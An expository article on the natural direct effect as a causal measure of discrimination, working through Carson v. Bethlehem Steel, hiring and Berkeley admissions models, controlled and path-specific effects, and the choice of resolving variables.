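# The natural direct effect as a measure of discrimination, and when a predictor can make it zero

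## Discrimination as a causal question

The natural direct effect is a quantity from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if something changed. It is how much an outcome would change on average if one of its causes took another value while certain intermediate variables kept the values they would have had without that change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl named it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), and credited the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland with essentially the same idea in 1992. Most of Pearl's examples were about drugs and their side effects, but one was a lawsuit over hiring discrimination.

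In that use, the cause is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that employers are legally barred from acting on, and the outcome is a decision about a person. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, applied this idea to statistical prediction. They proposed defining discrimination as an effect of the attribute on the outcome through causal paths that people judge illegitimate, and fitting predictors in which that effect is absent or small.

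Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, lists whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination among the questions that nobody can answer from the data alone. Hiring records show who got the job, but working out who would have got it under other circumstances also requires some knowledge of the process that produced the records.

### The Carson test

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The causal literature often quotes one sentence about what this means, from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), an unsigned opinion of a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit. Cathy Carson, who was white, lost her job before the end of her probation and sued for race discrimination. Her supervisor and her replacement were also white, and the trial court thought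 the replacement's race was enough to defeat her claim. The appeals judges disagreed. They imagined an employer that keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of its staff, but keeps white workers who rank anywhere in the top half. If that employer dismisses a black worker at the 60th percentile, it has discriminated, whoever gets the job next. They wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and "everything else had remained the same". Carson still lost, because the judges saw no evidence that race was the real reason for her dismissal. The company said she was a mediocre employee who could not get along with her co-workers.

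The first part of the sentence changes the attribute, and the second leaves everything else as it was. If an employer has turned down a woman, then on Nabi and Shpitser's reading the first part makes her a man applying to the same employer. The second gives this man the job characteristics she has as a woman, even if a man with her start in life would have ended up with a different CV. Causal theorists write this combination as a nested counterfactual. Pearl, Nabi and Shpitser all quote the court as saying "had been the same". The actual verb, "remained", arguably suits their reading better, since it refers to the values other things had before the change. The Seventh Circuit still uses this wording, most recently in *Wilson v. AIM Specialty Health* (2026), a case about pay and promotion.

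The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). The majority described the ordinary test of causation as an instruction to "change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. It added that an employer cannot escape liability by showing that it treats men and women comparably as groups. Under both opinions, the employer must also have acted intentionally or for a forbidden reason, which a causal effect does not require. So statisticians can formalise the Carson sentence, but a number computed from it does not settle whether an employer is liable.

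### Structural causal models

To formalise "had the employee been of a different race", we need a model in which we can change one thing and work out the consequences. The usual choice is a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term that stands for everything the model leaves out. A probability distribution over the background terms accounts for the differences between people. The equations are assignments and run only from causes to effects. For example, treating a symptom does not cure the disease that produces it, even though we can use algebra to solve the symptom's equation for the disease.

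Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build a small model of this kind for a famous case, admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In the data they use, men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. Let A be the applicant's sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), M the department (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities) and Y the decision (1 for admission). Each variable equals 1 when the condition beside it holds, and 0 otherwise:

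- A = 1 if U_A < 0.5
- M = 1 if U_M < 0.5 + λA
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + αA + βM

The three U's are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. U_M represents an applicant's inclination towards science and U_Y the impression left at an interview, with low numbers counting in the applicant's favour. The coefficient λ is how much being a man raises the chance of applying to a science department, β is how much applying there raises the chance of admission, and α is how much sex itself adds to that chance. With α = 0, β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the model reproduces the 14-point gap.

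A causal graph shows only the direct causal links in such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are A → M, M → Y and A → Y. An arrow means that a direct influence is possible, so the graph with A → Y is still correct when α = 0. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence of one variable on another.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To set A to 1, we replace the first equation above with A = 1 for every applicant and keep the other two equations and everyone's background terms. This removes any arrows into A from the graph. A person's potential outcome Y(1) is the value Y then takes for them, and setting A to 0 instead gives Y(0).

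Under the coefficients just given, an applicant with U_M = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5 applies to arts and humanities as a woman, because 0.6 is above 0.5, and is rejected, because 0.5 is above 0.1. As a man, the same person applies to sciences, because 0.6 is below 0.7, and is admitted, because 0.5 is below 0.8. So Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1. No real dataset could contain both outcomes, because each applicant is observed with only one sex.

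Average effects are easier to estimate than individual effects. The total effect of A on Y is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), which a randomised experiment would measure if one were possible. In the Berkeley model, the total effect is α + λβ = 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. This equals the raw admission gap between men and women because nothing in the model influences both sex and admission.

### The predictor as one more variable

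Everything said so far about the decision Y also applies to an algorithm's output. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, model a predictor as a node with its inputs as parents and no children. We write its output as Ŷ to distinguish it from the recorded outcome Y. Developers may fit the predictor to past values of Y, but the fitted predictor computes Ŷ only from its inputs, so the graph has no arrow from Y to Ŷ. The potential outcome Ŷ(1) is the output the predictor would give if A were set to 1 and the features responded to that change.

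Language models that score job applications are a current example. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,800 synthetic résumés from US population statistics and treated the score a model gives each one as the outcome variable. An applicant's race or sex can affect that score through education, work experience, name or address. Deleting the attribute from a predictor's inputs therefore does not end its influence, because the deletion removes the arrow A → Ŷ but leaves every path that runs through another input.

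Unlike a human decision, a predictor's output comes from an explicit equation, and anyone with access to that equation can change an input and see how the output changes. How race or sex affects the inputs is still an empirical question that can't be answered by examining the predictor's code.

### When group rates mislead

An analyst normally has data but no equations. Comparing the rates at which two groups get hired is not enough to establish discrimination, because the comparison may be confounded. A confounder is a common cause of the attribute and the outcome, and it makes the two move together (or hides the fact that they do) whether or not one affects the other. Pearl stresses that no statistical test can detect confounding by itself. Somebody has to judge what causes what, and they cannot fully check that judgement with observational data.

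Nabi and Shpitser give an invented example that shows how bad this can get. Some US states prohibit employers from discriminating on the basis of past convictions, so let the attribute A be a prior conviction, Y a hiring decision, and C the applicant's gender. Half the applicants are men. Of the men 99% have a conviction, and of the women 1%. The employer hires at these rates:

| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
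|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Women | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A conviction plainly hurts. It cuts a man's chances by 70% and a woman's by 80%. Now compare the two groups as wholes. Because there are as many men as women, 99% of the applicants with convictions are men, and 99% of those without are women. The observed hiring rates are therefore

- with a conviction: 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0595
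- without a conviction: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0515

People with convictions appear to do slightly better. A common US screening guideline, the four-fifths rule, treats a selection rate below 80% of the other group's as a sign of possible discrimination. In this example, the selection rate for people without convictions is about 87% of the rate for people with convictions, so the employer passes.

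Suppose instead that an experimenter could hand out convictions at random. Each arm of the trial would then be half men and half women, and the hiring rates would be

- everyone with a conviction: 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035
- everyone without: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

The total effect of a conviction is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09, so a conviction removes nearly three-quarters of an applicant's chances. The group rates suggest, if anything, a positive effect. This employer prefers men whether or not they have a record, and nearly everyone with a record is a man, so the advantage of being male hides the penalty for the conviction.

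Both calculations use the same four hiring rates and differ only in the weights. The observed rate weights men and women by their shares among people who actually have (or lack) a conviction. The causal rate weights them by their shares in the whole population, a step known as the adjustment formula:

mean of Y(a) = Σ_c E[Y | A = a, C = c] × P(C = c)

The formula gives the right answer because Nabi and Shpitser assume that gender is the only common cause of convictions and hiring. Real applicants would probably have others, such as poverty, and if these were unmeasured, the adjusted figure would also be wrong. The 99-to-1 split is extreme, as they acknowledge, and a less extreme split would produce a smaller error. Still, the example shows that a comparison of group rates can hide a large causal effect.

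How much confounding matters depends on the attribute. Nabi and Shpitser set it aside for gender, which they treat as randomly assigned at conception. It is harder to dismiss for race. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss a risk score used in Broward County, Florida, that classified non-White defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White defendants. Race and age may be associated in that population without either causing the other, so age could account for some of the gap.

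Demographic parity, the best-known fairness criterion that does not refer to causes, requires the average prediction to be the same in each group. For a yes-or-no prediction, Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, writes this as P(Ŷ = 1) being equal in the two groups. A predictor that copied the employer above would miss parity by less than one percentage point.

### What the total effect leaves open

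Removing confounding yields the total effect, but that answers only the first part of the Carson sentence. For the applicant who was rejected as a woman and admitted as a man, everything else did not remain the same, because changing her sex also changed the department she applied to. Pearl makes the corresponding point about hiring, where people sue employers over the direct influence of sex on the decision, not over any influence it has through applicants' qualifications.

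The total effect can be the same whether or not the admissions office favors men, as two versions of the Berkeley model show. In the first, as before, α = 0, β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2. The office pays no attention to sex, and the whole gap arises because men are more likely to apply to departments with higher admission rates. In the second, β is still 0.7, but λ = 0 and α = 0.14. Men and women choose departments in the same proportions, and the office adds 14 percentage points to every man's chance of admission. In both versions, the office admits 59% of men and 45% of women, and the total effect is 0.14.

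Most people would call the second office discriminatory, but the first is harder to judge. Plečko and Bareinboim say that a university might acceptably take account of department choice, though they also attribute the difference in choices to "various societal pressures", and someone who objects to those pressures may not want to excuse the gap they produce. The answer also depends on the setting. Nabi and Shpitser note that a physical fitness test may be a fair requirement for a construction worker but not for an accountant, even if sex affects the results in the same way. Before anyone can measure discrimination with a causal model, they have to say which part of the attribute's influence is objectionable.

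## The natural direct effect

In the Berkeley model, sex could affect admission through the choice of department. Department is then a mediator, a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. A mediator is a resolving variable, written R, if people judge the attribute's influence through it to be legitimate. Choosing resolving variables raises its own problems, so suppose for now that everybody agrees on one, a professional qualification that an employer may fairly consider. The natural direct effect (NDE) of group membership on hiring is then the part of the effect that does not pass through the qualification.

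### A counterfactual inside a counterfactual

Let A be an applicant's group, R the qualification (1 for those who have it) and Y the decision (1 for a job offer). In group 0, 80% of applicants have the qualification, against 50% in group 1. The employer hires at these rates:

| | Without the qualification | With the qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

One structural causal model that produces these figures is

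- R = 1 if U_R < 0.8 − 0.3A
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.2 − 0.1A + 0.4R

Here U_R and U_Y are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and there is no confounding.

Take an applicant with U_R = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.55. To change the group and leave the qualification as it was, we go through three steps:

1. Set A to 0 and note the qualification. Because 0.6 is below 0.8, the applicant has it, so R(0) = 1.
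2. Set A to 1, but keep R at the value from step 1 instead of letting it respond.
3. Work out the decision. The threshold is now 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and 0.55 is above it, so the employer makes no offer.

The result is the nested counterfactual Y(1, R(0)), the outcome if the attribute A were 1 while R took the value it would have had if A were 0. For this applicant, Y(1, R(0)) = 0. If A had been 0 throughout, the threshold would have been 0.6 and the applicant would have got the job, so Y(0) = 1.

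A second applicant has the same U_R but U_Y = 0.3. Both applicants would get an offer in group 0 but not in group 1, where neither would have the qualification, so the total effect is −1 for each. But Y(1, R(0)) = 1 for the second applicant, because 0.3 is below 0.5. The second applicant therefore loses the job only because of the missing qualification, while the first would lose it even with the qualification.

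Y(1, R(0)) combines two situations that cannot both be real, since nobody belongs to group 1 and has the qualifications that come from belonging to group 0. Nabi and Shpitser give a medical example that is easier to picture. Smoking exposes people to smoke and nicotine. If only the smoke causes lung cancer, then a non-smoker wearing a nicotine patch has a smoker's nicotine exposure and a non-smoker's cancer risk. It is much less clear whether race or sex can be separated into parts in a similar way.

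### Two effects that add up

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate the direct effect of an exposure from its effects through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, illustrate the problem with a programme that gets people to stop smoking. Stopping lowers both blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack, and a doctor might want to know how much of the reduction in risk does not come through blood pressure. Robins and Greenland called this part the pure direct effect. Pearl kept the definition but renamed it the natural direct effect. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the new name emphasises that the mediator keeps its natural variation from person to person.

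The natural direct effect and its partner, the natural indirect effect (NIE), are

- NDE = mean of Y(1, R(0)) − mean of Y(0)
- NIE = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(1, R(0))

The mean of Y(1, R(0)) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels when we add the two:

NDE + NIE = [mean of Y(1, R(0)) − mean of Y(0)] + [mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(1, R(0))]
= mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0) = total effect

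Pearl connected the definition to the *Carson* sentence by applying it to one person, for whom there is a natural direct effect if Y(1, R(0)) differs from Y(0). He called this a "direct literal translation" of the court's criterion. The move from A = 0 to A = 1 represents the change of race, and R(0) represents keeping everything else as it was. In his version, R contains all the applicant's other attributes. If R contains only some of them, the rest respond to the change of race, and the effect of race through them counts as direct.

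For the hiring example, we need three averages:

- mean of Y(0) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- mean of Y(1, R(0)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42
- mean of Y(1) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The middle line combines group 1's hiring rates with group 0's qualifications. With real data, that step needs assumptions stronger than those for a total effect. The effects on hiring are then

- NDE, bypassing the qualification = 0.42 − 0.52 = −0.10
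- NIE, through the qualification = 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12
- total effect = 0.30 − 0.52 = −0.22

So being in group 1 lowers the chance of an offer by 22 percentage points. Of these, 10 come from the employer treating equally qualified people differently, and 12 come from the difference in qualifications.

Suppose a law stops employers from asking about an applicant's sex, and they cannot infer it from anything else. Pearl suggests using the indirect effect, computed from data collected before the law, to predict the hiring gap that would remain, since that gap must come through qualifications. In our example, an employer who could not tell the groups apart and treated everyone as a member of group 0 would hire 52% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 12 points.

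### Fixing the mediator instead

Richardson and Rotnitzky observe that notions of a direct effect differ in what they mean by saying that the mediator "remained unchanged". In the natural direct effect, each person's R keeps the value it would have had at the baseline. A principal stratum direct effect covers only people whose R would be the same in either group, which in our model is 70% of applicants. The controlled direct effect sets R to one fixed value r for everyone:

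controlled direct effect at r = mean of Y(1, r) − mean of Y(0, r)

There is one controlled effect for each value of R. In the hiring example, the controlled effects are 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.10 without the qualification and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10 with it. Both equal the NDE, but only because this employer penalises group 1 by the same amount at either level. The controlled and natural effects are also equal in any linear model, so earlier researchers who worked with linear equations did not need to distinguish them.

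Suppose instead that the employer hires unqualified people from either group at a rate of 0.2, and everything else stays the same. The controlled direct effect is now 0 without the qualification and still −0.10 with it. Pearl shows that, without confounding, the NDE is an average of the controlled effects, weighted by how common each value of R is at the baseline. The NDE here is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.08.

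Which effect is more useful depends on the decision. If a training scheme were about to give every applicant the qualification, the controlled effect at R = 1 would be the gap that remained. To divide an existing gap into direct and indirect parts, we need the natural effect, because subtracting the controlled effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect. For example, if 80% of both groups had the qualification, the altered employer's total effect would be −0.08 and the controlled effect at R = 1 would be −0.10. The difference would be 0.02, even though group membership would not affect qualifications.

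In *Counterfactual fairness*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) of the credit-data company Experian base a training method on the controlled direct effect. They call a model fair if it does not learn this effect of the protected attribute on the recorded outcome. The features they hold fixed must be relevant and not themselves measure the attribute. For a loan decision with race as the attribute, income would normally qualify, but the race of the applicant's mother would not.

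Di Stefano and colleagues' model does not take the attribute as an input, but it can still reproduce a direct effect through features that stand in for the attribute. To prevent this, they estimate the direct effect in the recorded outcomes and define a corrected target, in which each group moves halfway towards the other. They then add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows when the model's scores depend on group membership, or on an applicant's estimated probability of belonging to the group, more strongly than the corrected target does. Developers need the attribute only during training.

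Requiring the controlled effect to be zero at every value of R is stricter than requiring the NDE to be zero. The NDE is an average of controlled effects, so it is zero when they are all zero, but it can also be zero because positive and negative effects cancel. The method only approximates the stricter requirement. Estimating a separate effect for every combination of features would be slow, so Di Stefano and colleagues average over people with the same estimated probability of group membership and assume that the direct effect hardly varies among them. If that assumption is wrong, effects can cancel in this average too.

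### The baseline matters

Unless stated otherwise, the NDE runs from A = 0 to A = 1, with R at its value under A = 0. The NDE from 1 to 0 is the mean of Y(0, R(1)) minus the mean of Y(1). In the running example this is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) − 0.30 = 0.10, the same size as the original −0.10 but with the opposite sign. The two NDEs can also differ in size. For the employer who penalises only qualified members of group 1, the NDE is −0.08 from 0 to 1 and +0.05 from 1 to 0, because the qualification is less common in group 1.

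The disagreement can be total. For example, if R = A and Y = A × R, then everyone in group 1 has the qualification, nobody in group 0 has it, and the employer hires only qualified people from group 1.

| Direction | Nested counterfactual | Outcome at the baseline | NDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Y(1, R(0)) = 1 × 0 = 0 | Y(0) = 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | Y(0, R(1)) = 0 × 1 = 0 | Y(1) = 1 | −1 |

Someone from group 0 who changed groups without gaining the qualification would still get no offer, while someone from group 1 who changed groups and kept the qualification would lose the job. With baseline 0, the NIE is 1 and the whole gap appears to come from qualifications, but with baseline 1, the NIE is 0 and the whole gap appears to come from direct discrimination. Pearl gives an example with the same structure, in which a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only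 in combination with aspirin.

The cause is an interaction, meaning that the direct effect changes with the value of R. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, separates out the interaction by writing the total effect as a sum of three terms, all in the direction from 0 to 1. These are the NDE, an indirect effect equal to the mean of Y(0, R(1)) minus the mean of Y(0), and an interaction term equal to the remainder. In the extreme case, the terms are 0, 0 and 1. A two-part decomposition has to include the interaction in one of its two effects. The definitions used here include it in the NIE, while *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) also gives the alternative of including it in the direct effect.

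The *Carson* sentence seems to give an auditor a way to choose the baseline when reporting on such an employer. The Seventh Circuit asked about an actual employee, so the baseline is the complainant's own group, as in Nabi and Shpitser's reading. Pearl instead uses men as the baseline, and his NDE is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them.

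Starting from the complainant doesn't help in the extreme case, though. The complainants are all in group 0, and every one of them would still have been turned down. An auditor who reported only this would clear an employer whose rule excludes any qualified member of group 0 who applies in future. It seems better to report the NDE in both directions, name the baseline each time, and add the controlled effects at the values of R that matter for the job.

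Plečko proposes testing for an interaction and leaving it out of the report only if the test finds no evidence of one. He tested five types of interaction in each of ten real datasets. Ten of the 50 tests were significant at the 5% level, and three remained so after correction for multiple testing. Before the correction, the interaction between direct and indirect effects was significant in four datasets, including US census data on sex and income, but not in data on race and reoffending. These tests can miss an interaction that has opposite signs in different subgroups, so a nonsignificant result is weak grounds for reporting a single number.

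No such test would work on the extreme case, because the records contain no qualified members of group 0. If the decision-maker is an algorithm, an auditor can instead test it on an invented applicant from group 0 who is qualified. If the decision-maker is a human employer, the auditor may have to say that the records are not enough to settle the matter.

### Differences and odds ratios

All the effects so far are differences between average outcomes, and on that scale 0 means no effect. Researchers who study yes-or-no outcomes often use odds ratios instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a hiring rate of 0.52 corresponds to odds of 0.52 / 0.48, or about 1.08. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a value of 1 means no effect. *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) points out that direct and indirect effects then multiply instead of adding. In the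 running example:

- NDE = (0.42 / 0.58) ÷ (0.52 / 0.48) = 0.67
- NIE = (0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.42 / 0.58) = 0.59
- total effect = (0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.52 / 0.48) = 0.40, which is the product of the other two

An NDE of 0.67 is a penalty for group 1 on this scale but would be a very large advantage on the difference scale. A reported NDE is therefore hard to interpret without its scale.

If the NDE is absent on one scale, it is absent on the other, but the two scales can rank employers differently. An employer who cuts a group's hiring rate from 0.52 to 0.42 and another who cuts it from 0.11 to 0.01 both have a difference of −0.10, but their odds ratios are 0.67 and 0.08. The scale also affects whether the baseline matters. On the difference scale, reversing the direction in the running example only changed the sign. With odds ratios, the NDE from 1 to 0 is (0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.30 / 0.70) = 1.56,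 whereas the reciprocal of 0.67 is about 1.50. The penalty for group 1 is constant as a difference but not as an odds ratio. Plečko therefore defines interactions separately for each scale.

### Direct effects within one group

The NDE averages over the whole population, while the counterfactual direct effect in *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) averages over the people who actually belong to one group. Among people whose actual value of A is a (0 or 1), it is the mean of Y(1, R(0)) minus the mean of Y(0). If nothing confounds the attribute and the outcome, it equals the NDE. Otherwise the groups differ in their baseline covariates C, the variables that the attribute does not affect, and the direct effect may be larger in one group than in the other.

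Nabi and Shpitser's invented employer, who turns away people with past convictions, shows how large the difference can be. That example has no mediator, so the whole effect of −0.09 is direct. It averages −0.14 for men and −0.04 for women, but men make up 99% of the people with convictions and only 1% of those without:

- among people with a conviction: 0.99 × (−0.14) + 0.01 × (−0.04) = −0.139
- among people without one: 0.01 × (−0.14) + 0.99 × (−0.04) = −0.041

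The penalty is therefore more than three times as large for people with convictions as it would be for people without them. −0.139 is a better measure than −0.09 of the harm the employer has done to the people it rejected for their records.

Conditioning on the group also makes it possible to explain the gap that appears in the raw data, which the NDE and NIE cannot do when there is confounding. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that

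observed gap = spurious effect + indirect effect from 0 to 1 − direct effect from 1 to 0

with both causal effects taken among people in group 1. The minus sign is there because the direct effect runs in the opposite direction. The spurious effect is how far the two groups' average outcomes would differ if everyone had A = 0, so it reflects only who belongs to each group. For the conviction example, it is 0.1985 − 0.0515 = 0.147. There is no indirect effect, and removing the conviction from those who have one would raise their hiring rate by 0.139. The observed gap of 0.008 in favour of people with convictions is what remains when a penalty of 13.9 points offsets most of a 14.7-point advantage from being mostly men.

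Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of a company that hires only on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers are much less likely to be hired than non-believers, but the total, natural and controlled effects of religion are all zero, and the spurious effect accounts for the entire gap. Zhang and Bareinboim treat such a gap as a third form of discrimination, alongside direct and indirect discrimination, although in their example the company can legitimately consider education.

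They also note that if the counterfactual direct effect is zero in every group, the NDE must be zero. But the NDE can also be zero when the effects in individual groups are not, because it is an average over the groups and a penalty in one can offset an advantage in another.

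## Resolving variables and path-specific effects

The hiring example assumed that everybody thought the qualification was fair to consider. With real applicants, someone has to decide which features are resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if the attribute influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". Data may help show that the influence exists, but whether to accept it is a moral judgement.

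Kilbertus and colleagues say that a variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not itself a resolving variable and at least one causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley graph, with department as the resolving variable, the path A → M → Y is acceptable but the direct path A → Y is not. Without any resolving variables, every causal path from the attribute to the decision is a problem. They call this the "skeptic viewpoint", since a path is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under the opposite "benevolent viewpoint", an analyst accepts every path except those through a proxy, which is a variable, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that should not affect the prediction.

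They also prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, features, outcome and prediction can always detect unresolved discrimination. The proof uses two models with features X₁ and X₂, in which the best prediction always equals X₁. In one model, the predictor uses X₁ directly, and in the other, it adds the attribute to X₂, which gives the same value as X₁ for everyone. If X₁ is a resolving variable, only the predictor that adds the attribute exhibits unresolved discrimination, even though both models generate the same joint distribution.

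### Direct relative to what?

Because the NDE bypassing R holds only R in place, any influence through the unresolved features X counts as direct. A linear model shows how this works:

- R = δA + U_R
- X = αA + γR + U_X
- Ŷ = w_A·A + w_X·X + w_R·R

The w's are the weights that the predictor gives its inputs. To find Ŷ(1, R(0)), we set A to 1 and leave R at its baseline value, U_R. Nothing holds X in place, so it responds to the change in A and becomes α + γU_R + U_X. The two predictions are

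- Ŷ(1, R(0)) = w_A + w_X(α + γU_R + U_X) + w_R·U_R
- Ŷ(0) = w_X(γU_R + U_X) + w_R·U_R

Subtracting one from the other gives

NDE of A on Ŷ, bypassing R = w_A + w_X·α

The coefficients γ and w_R drop out of the direct effect because they are on paths through R. They appear in the indirect effect, which is δ(w_R + w_X·γ).

Suppose that Ŷ is a hiring score and X is an applicant's longest unbroken spell of employment. Being a woman (A = 1) shortens this spell by two years, so α = −2. The predictor adds three points for each year, so w_X = 3, and doesn't use sex as an input, so w_A = 0, and so the NDE bypassing R is −6 points. An auditor who held both R and X fixed would get w_A, which is zero. Both figures are correct natural direct effects for the same predictor, and a vendor who preferred zero could get it by adding X to the variables held fixed.

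The formula also shows how the NDE differs from unresolved discrimination. If the predictor gave women six extra points, w_A would be 6 and the NDE would be zero. The predictor would still exhibit unresolved discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it, because their definition depends on whether an unblocked path exists, while the NDE adds up the effects along all such paths.

### Switching the attribute on along chosen paths

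Sorting whole variables into resolving and unresolved can be too coarse. Nabi and Shpitser describe an agency that hires construction workers. Let A be sex (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), M the applicant's number of children, W the result of a strength test and Y the hiring decision. Sex can affect both mediators, and the number of children can affect the test result, so there are four causal paths from A to Y. Nabi and Shpitser object to the direct arrow and to any influence of the number of children, since bearing children should not harm women's careers. But they think an agency can reasonably require strength for construction work.

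To measure only the objectionable part, we need a path-specific effect. Pearl defined it by deactivating every path except the ones of interest. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness* gives a procedure for any graph, which amounts to computing everything twice with the same background terms (*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) is the full title):

1. Set A to 0 and compute every variable.
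2. Set A to 1 and compute every variable again, working from causes to effects. If the arrow from a direct cause lies on a chosen path, use the cause's new value. Otherwise, use its value from step 1.

The path-specific effect is the mean of Y in step 2 minus its mean in step 1. The attribute is on along the chosen paths and off along the rest. If the chosen paths are all those that avoid R, the path-specific effect is the NDE bypassing R.

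For the construction job, the disallowed paths are A → Y, A → M → Y and A → M → W → Y. In step 2, the number of children responds to the change of sex and becomes M(1). The test result responds to the new number of children but not to sex itself, because A → W lies on no disallowed path, so it becomes W(0, M(1)). This is the result the applicant would get as a man with the number of children he would have had as a woman. The decision responds to all three, which gives

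unfair effect = mean of Y(1, M(1), W(0, M(1))) − mean of Y(0)

Nabi and Shpitser print a different formula for this example. In the notation used here, its nested counterfactual is Y(0, M(0), W(1, M(0))), which switches sex on only along A → W → Y, the route that their own text calls reasonable. It looks like a slip, but it would matter in practice. Suppose that Y is a score out of 100 and the model is linear, with these invented coefficients:

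| Path | Product of coefficients | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | −3 | −3 |
| A → M → Y | 0.5 × (−4) | −2 |
| A → M → W → Y | 0.5 × (−2) × 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A → W → Y | (−12) × 0.5 | −6 |

The unfair effect is −5.5 points out of a total of −11.5. An agency that used the printed formula and forced the result to zero would remove the 6-point difference due to strength and keep the 5.5-point penalty for being a woman and having children.

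Whether the path A → M → W → Y is unfair is debatable, because it runs through both the number of children and the test. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, disallow all paths through M in a graph of the same shape as the one above. They point out that the later arrows on such a path are unfair only because A → M is. One could also argue that an agency may act on an applicant's strength whatever explains it. W would then be an ordinary resolving variable, and the unfair effect would be the NDE bypassing W, which is −5.

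With that simpler choice, data cannot determine the effect without further assumptions, because the number of children would have to take the value it has when A is 1 along the path to the decision and the value it has when A is 0 along the path to the test. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* calls such a variable a recanting witness.

Judging paths one at a time also takes work. If every mediator can affect all the later ones, two mediators give four paths and ten give 1,024. Kilbertus and colleagues call a full treatment "tedious in practice" and think resolving variables and proxies cover most relevant cases.

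### Testing the argument

The case for measuring discrimination this way has three premises:

1. Some of the attribute's influence on a decision is legitimate.
2. Whether an influence is legitimate depends on the causal path it takes.
3. Any influence along the other paths is discrimination.

It follows that an effect along the other paths measures discrimination, and that a predictor should make this effect zero or small.

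The main argument that some influence is legitimate is that removing all of it seems wrong in some cases. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, also consider physically demanding jobs, and observe that a method which removes every difference between men and women might reject a man in favour of a much weaker woman. But how much influence is legitimate may depend on whose conduct is being judged. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, says that the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions through department choice is not unfair "as far as the college is concerned". A legislature reviewing the whole education system is responsible for more than a college is, and could reasonably object to the same path.

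The premise about paths needs a qualification, because the same path can be fair in one decision and unfair in another, as with the fitness test for construction workers and accountants. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) compares a physical job, where strength could be a resolving variable, with an athletics training programme whose recruiters might not want to give men an advantage for their strength. So whether a path is legitimate depends on the purpose of the decision. This is easy enough to accommodate if resolving variables are chosen separately for each application.

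Differences of degree are harder to deal with. A fire service could give a fitness test ten times the weight the work justifies, and the excess would run entirely along an approved path, where the NDE cannot detect it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a limit. Along an approved path, the attribute's effect on the prediction Ŷ should equal its effect on the recorded outcome Y.

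Their analysis of the Broward County data shows why a limit might be needed. They estimate that, through juvenile offences, prior offences and the current charge, race raises the reoffending rate by 5.1 percentage points and the rate at which the county's risk score predicts reoffending by 7.7 points. Even a court that approved of all three variables might object to the difference, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. But the limit is only as good as the recorded outcome. If Y is a past decision by the same fire service, a predictor can match it exactly and still give the test too much weight.

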